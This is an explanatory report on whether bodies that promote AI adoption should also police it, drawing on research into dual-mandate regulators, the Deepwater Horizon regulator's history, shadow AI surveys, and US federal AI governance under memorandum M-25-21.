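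Even mild pressure for speed may reduce safety. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return has accepted target dates for its decisions. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before those dates had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data.

### Bans and hidden use

An AI board cannot stop staff from opening a chatbot on their phones, whereas a drug regulator can keep a refused drug out of pharmacies. Defenders of combined bodies therefore argue that refusals lead staff to use AI secretly, and that a body which also supplies good tools will learn more about what staff are doing. Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Fortune that employers should treat shadow AI, the use of unapproved tools, as a sign that the approved ones leave gaps.

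Many workers have AI use they could hide. In a European Central Bank survey covering 11 euro-area countries, the share of workers who use AI on the job rose from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026).

The best evidence on how much of this use breaks the rules comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne survey of more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, which began in November 2024. The consulting firm KPMG paid part of the cost, but the university team ran the research independently. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 44% of the employees surveyed admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it.

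Neither figure measures the use of banned tools. A worker may break a policy by pasting a customer list into an approved chatbot, or hide that a chatbot drafted a report without breaking any rule. Only two in five workers said their employer had a policy on generative AI, which produces text or images. The published results also don't compare strict employers with lenient ones, so they cannot show that bans cause concealment.

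Government offices have shadow AI too. In *GenAI in the shadows*, Boucher, Tangi and colleagues surveyed public-sector managers in seven European Union countries for the European Commission. A substantial minority used generative AI in their own work or planned to, and their organisations had no policy for much of this use.

Evidence from workplaces that ban AI is thinner. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) draws on interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked for companies that disallowed generative AI. Some of the eight admitted using it secretly. One participant with informal authority over colleagues had "turned a blind eye" to such use when it seemed to improve the work. These workers may have had more reason than most to break a ban, because AI can save them time they would otherwise lose to inaccessible software.

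Surveys by technology companies produce higher numbers, largely because of how they word their questions. Lenovo, which sells computers, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations and found that up to a third used AI without oversight from the IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office professionals said they had used tools that they thought their employer did not permit, as TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reported. Unapproved use is not always secret. In a 2025 survey of 1,003 employed American adults by the news site Cybernews, which MarketingProfs summarised, 59% used tools that their employer had not approved, but 57% said that their direct manager knew and supported it.

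Whether a ban does more harm than good depends on how many people obey it. Imagine a hospital department with 100 staff, where people using a chatbot on their own phones cause ten patient data leaks a year per 100 users, and people using an approved, monitored chatbot cause two. If the hospital bans chatbots and 30 people keep using them, it can expect three leaks a year. If it approves the monitored one, and 80 people use it while five stay on their phones, it can expect 2.1. Approval is safer here, but a ban that left only 15 secret users would be safer still, with 1.5 expected leaks. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves the risk close to where it started. The result of such a model depends on its assumptions about obedience, and surveys have not yet measured obedience well.

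Supporters of a split can accept all of this. Much shadow AI seems to come from poor supply and unclear rules. In the survey that Fortune reported, 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 52% of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free ones. A promotion office could buy licences and explain the rules while a separate reviewer set the conditions. Staff might also be more willing to admit a leak to an office that could not discipline them.

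### Duplication, contradiction and gaps

The economics blog Money and Banking compares taking supervision away from a central bank to having several generals command the same army. The Federal Reserve's paper gave Northern Rock, a British bank that got into trouble in 2007, as an example. The United Kingdom had taken bank supervision away from the Bank of England in a reform announced in 1997, so the Bank, the Financial Services Authority and the Treasury all had a part in the response. Many observers thought confusion over who held which powers and information made the problems worse.

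An AI programme could suffer in the same way. A ministry's innovation fund might require a town council to launch its benefits chatbot by March, while the regulator wants six more months of testing. Each might also assume the other was checking how the chatbot handled languages other than English. US federal policy treats governance as a way to enable adoption, and gives both jobs to the same officials to avoid such clashes.

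A second body with a veto also refuses more good proposals. In the earlier hospital example, one tool in five has a flaw, a sound tool is worth $10,000 and a flawed one costs $40,000. If a single board approves 90% of sound tools and 20% of flawed ones, it lets through 72 sound tools and four flawed ones from 100 proposals, worth $560,000 in total. If a second board, equally accurate and making its mistakes independently, must also approve each tool, an average of 64.8 sound tools and 0.8 flawed ones get through, worth $616,000. The second veto is worthwhile at these values, but if a flawed tool cost less than $22,500, the hospital would do better with one board. If both boards relied on the same vendor's report, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would add little except delay.

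Some of the gaps in the Federal Reserve's paper arose because Congress had divided oversight among several regulators. The paper lists firms such as American International Group and Lehman Brothers, which escaped the Fed's stricter supervision because weaker regimes covered them. Moving promotion elsewhere need not divide oversight, and a single safety body with authority over every AI tool in a hospital could leave fewer gaps than several committees with mixed duties.

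Carrigan's research on American federal agencies gives defenders of combined bodies some support, even though it finds that regulators with other major duties perform worse on average than other agencies. It also finds that combining conflicting goals can be better than dividing them when the work behind them overlaps. Separating the jobs within an agency reduces the conflict but makes it harder to share work. Carrigan offers this as a reason why combined regulators still do worse when the analysis allows for unclear goals. Legislatures may also combine the jobs where they are hardest to separate, so the average gap in performance does not predict how a split would affect any one agency.

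Carrigan also argues that the case for combining the two jobs depends on whether outside events align their goals. A widely reported chatbot error that harms a patient damages both safety and staff willingness to use AI, so a hospital board has reason to prevent it whichever job it cares about more. A rival hospital's announcement that it has put AI on every ward puts the goals in conflict.

Supporters of splitting promotion from policing would handle the practical problems with shared application files, a common timetable and a legal duty to exchange incident reports. These measures would remove most of the duplication but not every contradiction. If the fund still wants a launch in March and the regulator still wants it in September, somebody has to decide, and that may be a minister who wants the launch to go ahead.

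## The case that politics, money and legal powers matter more than structure

Supporters of this third view think overseers mostly do what the politicians above them, their budgets and their legal powers allow. If a minister settles every serious clash, the minister's wishes may matter more than the number of bodies. On this view, governments split agencies after disasters partly because lawmakers feel they have to do something.

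The fullest evidence comes from Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, who tested the usual criticism of combined regulators in a Harvard dissertation (2012), the book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) and a journal article (2018). He holds a qualified version of the third view. In Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018), he said that organisation does matter, but that every design has problems and a reorganisation replaces one set of problems with another.

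### Scores for 144 agencies

Three famous failures cannot show whether combined regulators do worse in general, because people remember disasters and forget the agencies that do two jobs well. A fair test needs comparable scores for many agencies. George W. Bush's administration produced such scores from 2002 to 2008, when examiners at the Office of Management and Budget worked with agencies to rate almost every federal programme using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool.

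Half of each programme's grade measured its results, meaning how far it had met its goals, and the other half covered design, planning and management. Carrigan used only the results score, which ran from 0 to 100. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged the scores for each agency, weighting them by funding. He counted an agency as combined if it ran at least one programme that regulates and at least one that does something else, such as making grants or loans.

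| Type of agency | Number | Average results score | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Combined | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The combined agencies scored nine points lower than all the others, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in fifty. A Republican White House might have marked down liberal-leaning agencies, so Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and its political leaning, as rated by outside experts. The gap was then 9.5 points, about a fifth of the average combined agency's score, and it was the same size when he compared agencies only with others in the same department. A review of the book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives larger gaps of 32% with pure regulators and 17% with agencies that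 did not regulate, apparently because they are measured against the combined agencies' lower scores. Measured against the higher scores, the gaps are 24% and 15%.

Agencies' scores varied widely around these averages. The best combined agency scored 86.8, far above the typical single-purpose agency. Structure, political leaning and funding together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores.

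The combined agencies' regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and their other programmes 48.2, so they did both jobs about equally badly. Supporters of separation would expect them to have neglected oversight in particular. But the scores don't show whether one job took priority over the other, because they measure each programme against its own goals. A safety programme whose goals were kept modest to suit an industry could still have met them.

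Combining different kinds of work didn't always lower the scores. Carrigan ran the same test on agencies that mixed other types of programme, such as research, loans or competitive grants. Of the six types, only services delivered directly by federal employees were linked to clearly lower scores when an agency combined them with something else.

Carrigan also tested the most common explanation for the gap, that two missions leave staff confused, using federal staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 200,000 responses. Agencies whose staff understood how their work related to the goals did score higher, and combined agencies had slightly fewer such staff. But allowing for this only cut the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2, and it made no difference when he compared agencies within the same department. He suspected instead that the combined agencies did worse because their work was harder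 to coordinate.

### Supporting and restraining the same people

Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to both support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position were less sure of their agency's priorities, which helps explain the poorer results.

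The Social Security Administration shows how this can happen. Wilson admired the agency for its clear mission of paying benefits. When it began evaluating disability claims, staff who had thought of themselves as beneficiaries' advocates had to judge claimants instead. According to research by Martha Derthick that Carrigan cites, the change nearly tore the agency apart.

Carrigan also warns that the usual remedies can hurt performance even when they resolve the original conflict. Staff may neglect the lowest goals if managers rank them, and the two sides may fail to coordinate if managers separate conflicting missions inside the organisation. Carrigan advises concentrating reform on cases where an agency's programmes pull the same target in opposite directions.

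An AI ministry that followed this advice would not need to separate all of its promotion work from its policing. Teaching civil servants to use chatbots and fining careless software vendors involve different people, so one office could probably do both. The worry is an office that pays a vendor to expand and then decides whether to fine it.

### How far to trust the scores

The government scored its own agencies. Carrigan argues that the scores went through several layers of review, and that random mistakes would blur the gap between combined and other agencies without creating a false one. Political bias is harder to dismiss. A conservative shift in an agency's leaning, roughly the distance between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior, was associated with an 11-point rise in its score, which is more than the penalty for combining jobs. Perhaps agencies that shared the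 president's outlook performed better, or perhaps the president's budget office scored them too generously. The first explanation would support the view that politics matters more than structure, but the second would only show that the scores are biased.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether an agency prevented harm. The Cato Institute's reviewer points out that a heavy-handed regulator that efficiently destroyed an industry might score well. A regulator that completed every planned inspection but missed a critical fault might also score well.

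Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The comparison closest to a full split, between these 11 and the 38 combined agencies, shows a gap of about 15 points. However, a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the true gap could be anywhere from one or two points to nearly thirty. The combined group also includes any agency that regulates and does something else, whereas the argument about dual mandates concerns only agencies whose jobs conflict.

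The largest weakness is that nobody assigned these structures at random. Carrigan considers whether poor performance might cause restructuring. He argues that if politicians broke up the worst combined agencies, the survivors would look better than combined agencies really are, so the true penalty would be larger than 9.5 points. The bias could also run the other way if legislatures tend to combine the jobs that are hardest to separate. The scores do not follow any agency through a split, so they are not evidence of how much an agency would gain from one.

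### The Minerals Management Service before the spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Many people blamed the Minerals Management Service, an agency of about 1,600 people in the Department of the Interior. The agency leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated the safety of their drilling. Critics said an agency that did the leasing and collected the revenue would never be strict about safety. A month after the explosion the Interior Secretary announced that the department would split the agency into three.

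There was plenty of evidence that the agency was lax. Investigators found that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted lunches, sports tickets and hunting trips from the companies they oversaw. Some of its scientists told reporters that managers overruled them when their studies pointed to environmental risks. Talks with the industry about safety management systems began in 1991, but the resulting standard stayed voluntary until after the spill. Carrigan accepts these facts and asks how much of the behaviour came from the agency's structure.

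Part of his answer is why the agency existed. Before 1982 the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases, while the U.S. Geological Survey supervised them and collected the royalties. The Survey, a scientific body, collected them badly. Companies took oil without reporting it, and a commission put the government's losses at several hundred million dollars a year. The House Appropriations Committee said that dividing the work had caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". The Department of the Interior combined the work in a new agency to solve these problems, then split it again almost thirty years later to solve different ones. In the Policy Perspectives interview, Carrigan describes this as a common cycle, in which governments break up an agency after a disaster and put it back together some twenty years later.

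Carrigan finds little sign that collecting revenue weakened safety regulation. The agency's revenue and offshore staff barely worked together. In 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget staff were in Colorado and fewer than 1% were in Louisiana, where most of the engineers worked. Offshore staff didn't pass on corrected production figures, which the revenue staff needed to check that companies had paid the right amount. An agency that sacrificed safety for money should also have been good at collecting it, but from 1986 to 2009 congressional auditors devoted 34 reports mainly to its revenue collection and only seven to its offshore work.

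Critics also pointed out that from the 1990s Congress let the agency fund its offshore work partly from oil companies' payments. Carrigan replies that the money came only from rent on leases that were not yet producing, so an official who wanted to protect that income had a reason to refuse drilling permits. Selling more leases would have raised more rent, but Congress fixed in advance how much the agency could keep.

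The same offshore group handled both leasing and safety regulation, its staff worked closely together, and Carrigan agrees that this created the conditions for conflict. But the structure alone cannot explain why leasing won. The group could just as well have favoured safety and neglected leasing, and for some years its political overseers seemed to want something closer to that.

### One structure under two political climates

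The offshore group handled both leasing and regulation from 1982 until the spill, while the politics around it changed. Carrigan traces that political change using hearings, budgets, laws and opinion polls.

In the agency's first 13 years, Congress held 21 hearings that seriously discussed offshore regulation. Over the next 15 years it held one, mainly about handing onshore regulation to the states. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, President George H. W. Bush banned new drilling along much of the coast and Congress added further bans. The agency closed its Atlantic office.

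In 1995 Congress passed a law that suspended royalties on new deep-water leases in the Gulf until they had produced a good deal of oil or gas. The average depth of water in which companies produced oil there grew by less than four feet a month in the five years before the law, and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after. Neither the companies nor the agency had much experience at such depths, so they developed standards together. Critics later saw this cooperation as a sign of capture, but the government rewarded it at the time. In 1997 the agency won an award from Vice President Al Gore's office, partly for its efforts to become "customer focused".

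The pressure continued under both parties. A 2006 law required the agency to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year, including 5.8 million that had been off limits. President Obama announced an expansion of offshore drilling weeks before the explosion. Public opinion had moved the same way. In 1991, almost four times as many Americans told the polling company Gallup they would put the environment ahead of economic growth as said the opposite. By early 2010, more chose growth than the environment, for the first time in the poll's history.

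The budget for safety regulation fell about 2% a year in real terms from 1983 to 1996, much less than the budgets for leasing and the search for new oil. It then grew about 2% a year until 2009, while the other two grew almost 4%. Congress was therefore increasing the regulators' funding in the years when drilling expanded. But these figures imply that the regulators had roughly the same real budget in 2009 as in 1983, and by then they were overseeing wells in far deeper water.

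Carrigan concludes that a regulator with no other job would have faced the same laws and pressure, and would probably not have behaved very differently. If it had resisted, people would have called it a rogue agency. He accepts that splitting an agency could help if it made officials better able to withstand the pressure.

This reading explains the timing of the change better than structure does, but it has gaps. Nobody can observe how a separate safety agency would have behaved in the same years, and such an agency might have changed what Congress wanted. Congress asked few questions about safety partly because spills were rare. Offshore work spilled almost 380,000 barrels from 1965 to 1970 and about 10,000 from 1992 to 1997, and the existing agency often cited the industry's record to justify its cooperative approach. A separate agency with nothing to lease would have had less reason to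 reassure Congress and more reason to point out that a good record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

Structure and politics may also have worked together. In the mid-1990s President Clinton's programme to streamline government listed the agency for possible abolition. The Cato Institute's reviewer suggests that bringing in revenue helped it survive. If so, its mixture of jobs gave it a reason to please politicians. A body that only enforced safety rules would have had no revenue to offer and might have been easier to cut.

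Neither explanation fits the gifts well. One employee of the Louisiana office told investigators that almost all of its inspectors had worked for oil companies, and that some had been friends with industry staff all their lives. Moving the inspectors to a separate agency would not have changed those ties.

### When one agency can adjust and two cannot

*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents Carrigan's formal model and shows why the history of the Service gives no simple rule. In the fuller version in the dissertation, a politician who cares about both a regulatory goal and another goal assigns the two jobs to one agency or to two. A combined agency may misjudge which goal matters more, but it can move staff and money between the jobs when conditions change, which two separate agencies cannot easily do.

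Suppose a ministry both helps hospitals adopt AI and checks the tools they use. If a wave of new vendors suddenly made adoption easier but checking much harder, a single office could move people from adoption to checking within weeks. This flexibility is most useful when events can affect the two goals in unrelated ways. But that is also when the office does the most damage if it misreads the politician's priorities, because it has more freedom to move resources to the wrong job. When events help or harm both goals together, combining the jobs brings less benefit and less danger.

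The politician's preferences are also central to the model. The case for a single agency is stronger the more the politician wants both goals to succeed, and weaker if the politician would happily give up one for the other.

### How politicians control an overseer

Politicians can control an agency without changing its structure. They choose its leaders, set its budget, write its legal duties and call its officials to hearings. Presidents can also issue orders without asking Congress. According to Carrigan's summary of the research, findings differ on how well particular tools work. One study found that budget cuts in the early 1980s had little effect on enforcement by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Another found that congressional oversight and budgets were important predictors of activity at several regulators, including the EPA. A third found that over 50 years the political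 views of Congress, and especially of the committee in charge, affected the Food and Drug Administration's inspections.

Formal independence weakens political control of an agency but doesn't remove it. Even at commissions whose members the president cannot easily dismiss, the chair usually resigns when a new president takes office. Daniel Carpenter's research on the history of American agencies found that real autonomy is hard to win. An agency needs abilities that nobody else has, a reputation for using them, and support from groups so varied that opposing it is politically risky. A new AI safety body would have none of these at first.

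Legal powers matter because they determine what an overseer can do when it disagrees with a decision. The Minerals Management Service could not lawfully refuse to offer the acres listed in the 2006 law for lease, whatever its scientists thought of the risks. A separate safety agency could not have refused either, unless Congress had given it a veto over leasing.

### Two AI agencies under one minister

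Carrigan studied no AI offices, so applying his findings to one is an inference. Suppose a digital minister splits an AI office into one agency that promotes AI in public services and another that reviews it for safety. The review agency has 20 staff who can each properly examine 10 systems a year, enough to cover the 200 systems that public bodies launch annually. The minister then tells the promotion agency to double the number of launches but leaves the review budget unchanged.

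The reviewers can now examine half of the 400 systems properly or give each one half the time. If they examine half properly, and one system in ten has a serious flaw, about 20 flawed systems a year will go into use without a proper check. The split is complete on paper and the reviewers may be entirely honest, but the minister has decided the outcome by setting the target and the budget, and it would have been the same if all the staff had stayed in one office.

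Carrigan's own statistics limit this argument. When he compared agencies within the same department, which answered to the same Cabinet secretary, combined agencies still scored 9.5 points lower than single-purpose ones, so structure still mattered. But most of the single-purpose agencies did no regulating, and the combined agencies did both of their jobs about equally badly. Splitting an AI agency in two might therefore improve its work on both jobs without changing which one takes priority when they conflict.

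To change that, the law would have to limit the minister's power, for example by tying the review budget to the number of launches, forbidding any system from going live without a review, and protecting the head of review from dismissal. A minister who wanted to weaken oversight would then have to change the law in public. A legislature could give the same protections to a review unit inside a combined office, and that unit might then provide better oversight than a separate agency without them.

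## United States federal agencies: chief AI officers and governance boards

In American federal agencies, the people who review risky AI systems work for the agency that wants to use them, and the rules give them no special protection from being overruled. Those rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued on 3 April 2025 to replace M-24-10, a Biden administration memorandum from March 2024. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not apply its safeguards. The Department of Defense must apply them to its other systems but does not have to publish a list of its AI uses.

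### One official with both jobs

Every agency must have a chief AI officer. To promote AI, the officer encourages its use across the agency, advises the agency's head and gives guidance on investment. To oversee it, the officer sets up the process for deciding which uses are high-impact, arranges for independent review, tracks how well high-impact systems perform and checks that the agency follows the rules. The officer can also exempt pilots from the safeguards by certifying them, and can grant waivers.

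An agency can appoint a chief AI officer who already has another job. In autumn 2025 the chief information officers of the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, who run their departments' computer systems, were also the chief AI officers, according to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025). An official with both posts may have to check systems that their own staff chose and installed. Elsewhere, some chief AI officers are career officials with technical expertise and dedicated staff, as Langevin found in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026).

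The roughly two dozen largest agencies must also have an AI governance board. The agency's second-in-command chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and the members include officials responsible for privacy, civil rights, law, budgets and cybersecurity. The board coordinates AI policy, but M-25-21 does not give it a vote on individual systems or waivers, so the chief AI officer can grant a waiver even if the civil rights official objects. Some agencies go further than the memorandum requires. Langevin reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, sends waiver requests to both its chief AI officer and its board, though that officer co-chairs the board.

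The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new policy recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates" and contrasted this with overseeing layers of bureaucracy. It also called for them to promote lower-risk AI and reduce the risks of higher-impact AI. That is a reasonable way to reconcile the two jobs, but it depends on sorting systems correctly by risk, and the chief AI officer is in charge of that process while also being expected to advocate for AI.

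Before 2025, M-24-10 already required chief AI officers to promote innovation as well as manage risk. M-24-10 also required the officer or an advisory board to evaluate each risky system, whereas M-25-21 allows any employee who did not help develop the system to do so. This change could have strengthened oversight by taking the review away from the official who promotes AI, but M-25-21 does not specify the reviewer's rank or reporting line. Langevin also notes that M-25-21 dropped the requirements for plain-language public notices and for letting people opt out of some AI decisions, and that it added the exemption for pilots.

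Langevin regards the new waivers as more permissive too, but FedScoop reports that the 2024 policy already allowed them on the same grounds.

M-25-21 removed an outside check on agencies. Agencies that could not meet M-24-10's December 2024 deadline could ask the Office of Management and Budget for more time, which approved five short extensions for Homeland Security, according to FedScoop. M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions, so a late agency must stop using the AI system, or its own officials must find a way to exempt it.

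### Seven safeguards and three ways around them

If an agency buys software that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud, the software needs seven safeguards, because detecting fraud in government services is on the list of uses that officials must presume to be high-impact.

Before launch, the agency must test the software under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment of its benefits, costs and possible harms. After launch, staff must monitor it for errors and harm. The agency must train the people who use it, and a human must be able to oversee it and step in, with a fail-safe where practicable. Claimants must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal, when appropriate. Users and the public must have a way to comment.

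The impact assessment includes an independent review. Someone inside the agency who did not work on the software reads the assessment and writes down any concerns. These comments must go to the official who will accept the risk and sign the assessment. The reviewer cannot stop the launch, and the official does not have to act on the comments, even if they warn that the software wrongly flags too many disabled claimants.

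An agency can avoid some or all of these steps in three ways.

| Way around the safeguards | Who decides | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that the use is not high-impact | An agency official, who must notify the chief AI officer in writing | The chief AI officer can reverse the decision |
| Run the system as a pilot | The chief AI officer | The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and safeguards still apply where practicable |
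| Waive one or more safeguards | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and renew it every year |

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) set a date for publishing summaries of waivers but none for explaining labels. It also required information about safeguards only for high-impact uses in full deployment. An official who wanted to avoid the safeguards would therefore find it easier to change a system's label, or call it a pilot, than to ask for a waiver.

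The "high-impact" label depends on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. If an agency receives 50,000 claims and caseworkers investigate only the 1,000 that its software flags, the software has chosen every person the agency investigates. An official could still argue that the software is not a principal basis for any decision, because a caseworker examines the evidence before accusing anyone. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, but officials must judge how much the human relies on the AI.

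### What agencies reported for 2025

The Office of Management and Budget collects each agency's list of AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies labelled 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. Outside that department, only about 7% of uses were high-impact.

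News reports disagree about how quickly the number of disclosed federal AI uses grew in 2025. Government Executive reported an increase of 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* put it at nearly 70%. They used the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024, with Government Executive starting from 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found growth of 69%, and its percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. The smaller 2024 total is probably an early tally from before every agency had filed, so 70% is the better figure.

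Even the 70% figure overstates the growth in agencies' use of AI. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that the main cause was fuller reporting, including of research projects previously left out. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. Some of that increase may also come from better reporting, since the Office had clarified its instructions.

High-impact uses fell from 16.5% of the inventory in 2024, when the label was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", to 12.3% in 2025, although their number rose from 351 to 445. NASA's research projects account for part of the fall in share, because only one of its 425 uses was high-impact. Leaving NASA out raises the 2025 share to about 14%.

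Brookings tested for relabelling by matching more than 1,000 uses that appeared under the same name in both years. Agencies kept the stricter label on 175 of the uses that had it in 2024 and removed it from 32. They added it to eight others. If officials had only been correcting random mistakes, they should have added the label about as often as they removed it, and a split as uneven as 32 to eight would occur less than one time in a thousand.

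A change in the rules explains some of the imbalance. Both memoranda define the risky category by whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, but M-24-10's list of uses presumed to be risky also covered AI that significantly influenced an outcome, which is easier to show. Agencies cited the narrower "principal basis" test in more than half of the 32 removals. These officials may have applied the new rule faithfully, in which case the rule itself favoured promotion.

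Across the government, officials decided that 110 uses on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory had 46 such uses, compared with 51 active uses it did label high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was a tool from the software company Palantir that helps immigration officers extract information from records. The department said the tool's output was only address data and was not a principal basis for decisions. That describes the output accurately, but an address can determine whose home officers visit.

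FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact. The share was 23% at Homeland Security and 36% at the Justice Department. One health department project, still in development, would use AI for the initial scoring of essays from nursing scholarship applicants. It had a risk label in 2024 but was not listed even as presumed high-impact in 2025. Since the definition of high-impact AI includes effects on access to education, omitting the label is hard to defend unless people will score every essay afresh.

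Other errors look more like confusion, since officials trying to evade the rules would probably have been more consistent. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but Brookings found that only one called it high-impact. Two Homeland Security agencies gave similar reasons about how little their decisions depended on AI, but only one applied the high-impact label.

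### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had a year to put the safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the published inventories.

Veterans Affairs had the most work to do and gave the fullest account. It answered the nine safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help to review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or returned them to development. One would expect a working oversight process to take these actions, but seven of the nine questions are multiple-choice, so the answers do not show how good the testing was. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the department had published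 more detail about protecting veterans the year before.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet requirements. Its new inventory lists only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The previous version gave no risk levels, so outsiders cannot tell which uses the department stopped or how risky they were. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring plan as unfinished.

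The Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as "not high-impact", which removed the need for safeguards. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The change may well have been right, since a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a records management system.

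Energy also reported one of the few waivers that FedScoop found. Its chief AI officer waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had labelled the tool "not high-impact", so the review requirement did not apply and the waiver seems unnecessary. It may reflect extra caution or muddled record-keeping, but it isn't good evidence that an officer used a waiver to put a risky system into service.

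FedScoop found no updated inventories from the departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, or Health and Human Services, and none of the five responded to its questions. Published figures from Justice and Homeland Security suggest that the two had about 165 high-impact uses, roughly 70% of the government's total outside Veterans Affairs. For most high-impact AI outside Veterans Affairs, the public therefore could not tell whether officials had applied the safeguards or stopped the systems by the deadline.

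One of these systems was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people by comparing their faces and fingerprints with government records. Homeland Security began using it in May 2025. According to FedScoop, its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had not finished the impact assessment or set up a way for people to contest a result as of January 2026. M-25-21 did not require these safeguards until April, so officers were using the app on the street for most of a year before the safeguards were due.

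### What has changed since the deadline

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July 2026, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had filled in most of the safeguard information for high-impact uses and had retired two high-impact ICE tools. One was the Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to disappear while their cases were pending. The other screened job applicants' résumés. The department did not say whether it retired either tool because of safety, cost or poor performance.

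Other changes in the same update made oversight harder to follow. The border agency removed the high-impact label from an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". The deletions may follow the reporting rules, which require those entries only for deployed high-impact uses, but they leave the public with less information about a system just when officials excuse it from the safeguards.

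In one case, the airport security agency instead raised a screening tool's label to high-impact and published information about its safeguards. The department also disclosed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the earlier inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, had told the public that it had no high-impact uses of AI. In September 2026 its inspector general reported that the agency had no process for identifying such uses and had never convened its AI governance board. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a dispute over a $300,000 pilot with Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans. The agency had left the pilot out of its AI inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot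 was high-impact, but managers said it was not, even though the software might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, had already criticised the same agency in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, for not consistently reporting its AI uses. GAO found similar problems with the inventory at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. GAO's IRS audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, also found that gaps in staff skills could substantially affect the agency's plans to expand its use of AI. The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations.

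M-25-21 remained in force through these changes, and new guidance has mostly encouraged more use of AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service, advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring are not high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) reports that these uses include evaluating applicants. The office reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and logic behind an AI's work before adopting it, the official's review, rather than the AI's output, generally justifies the decision.

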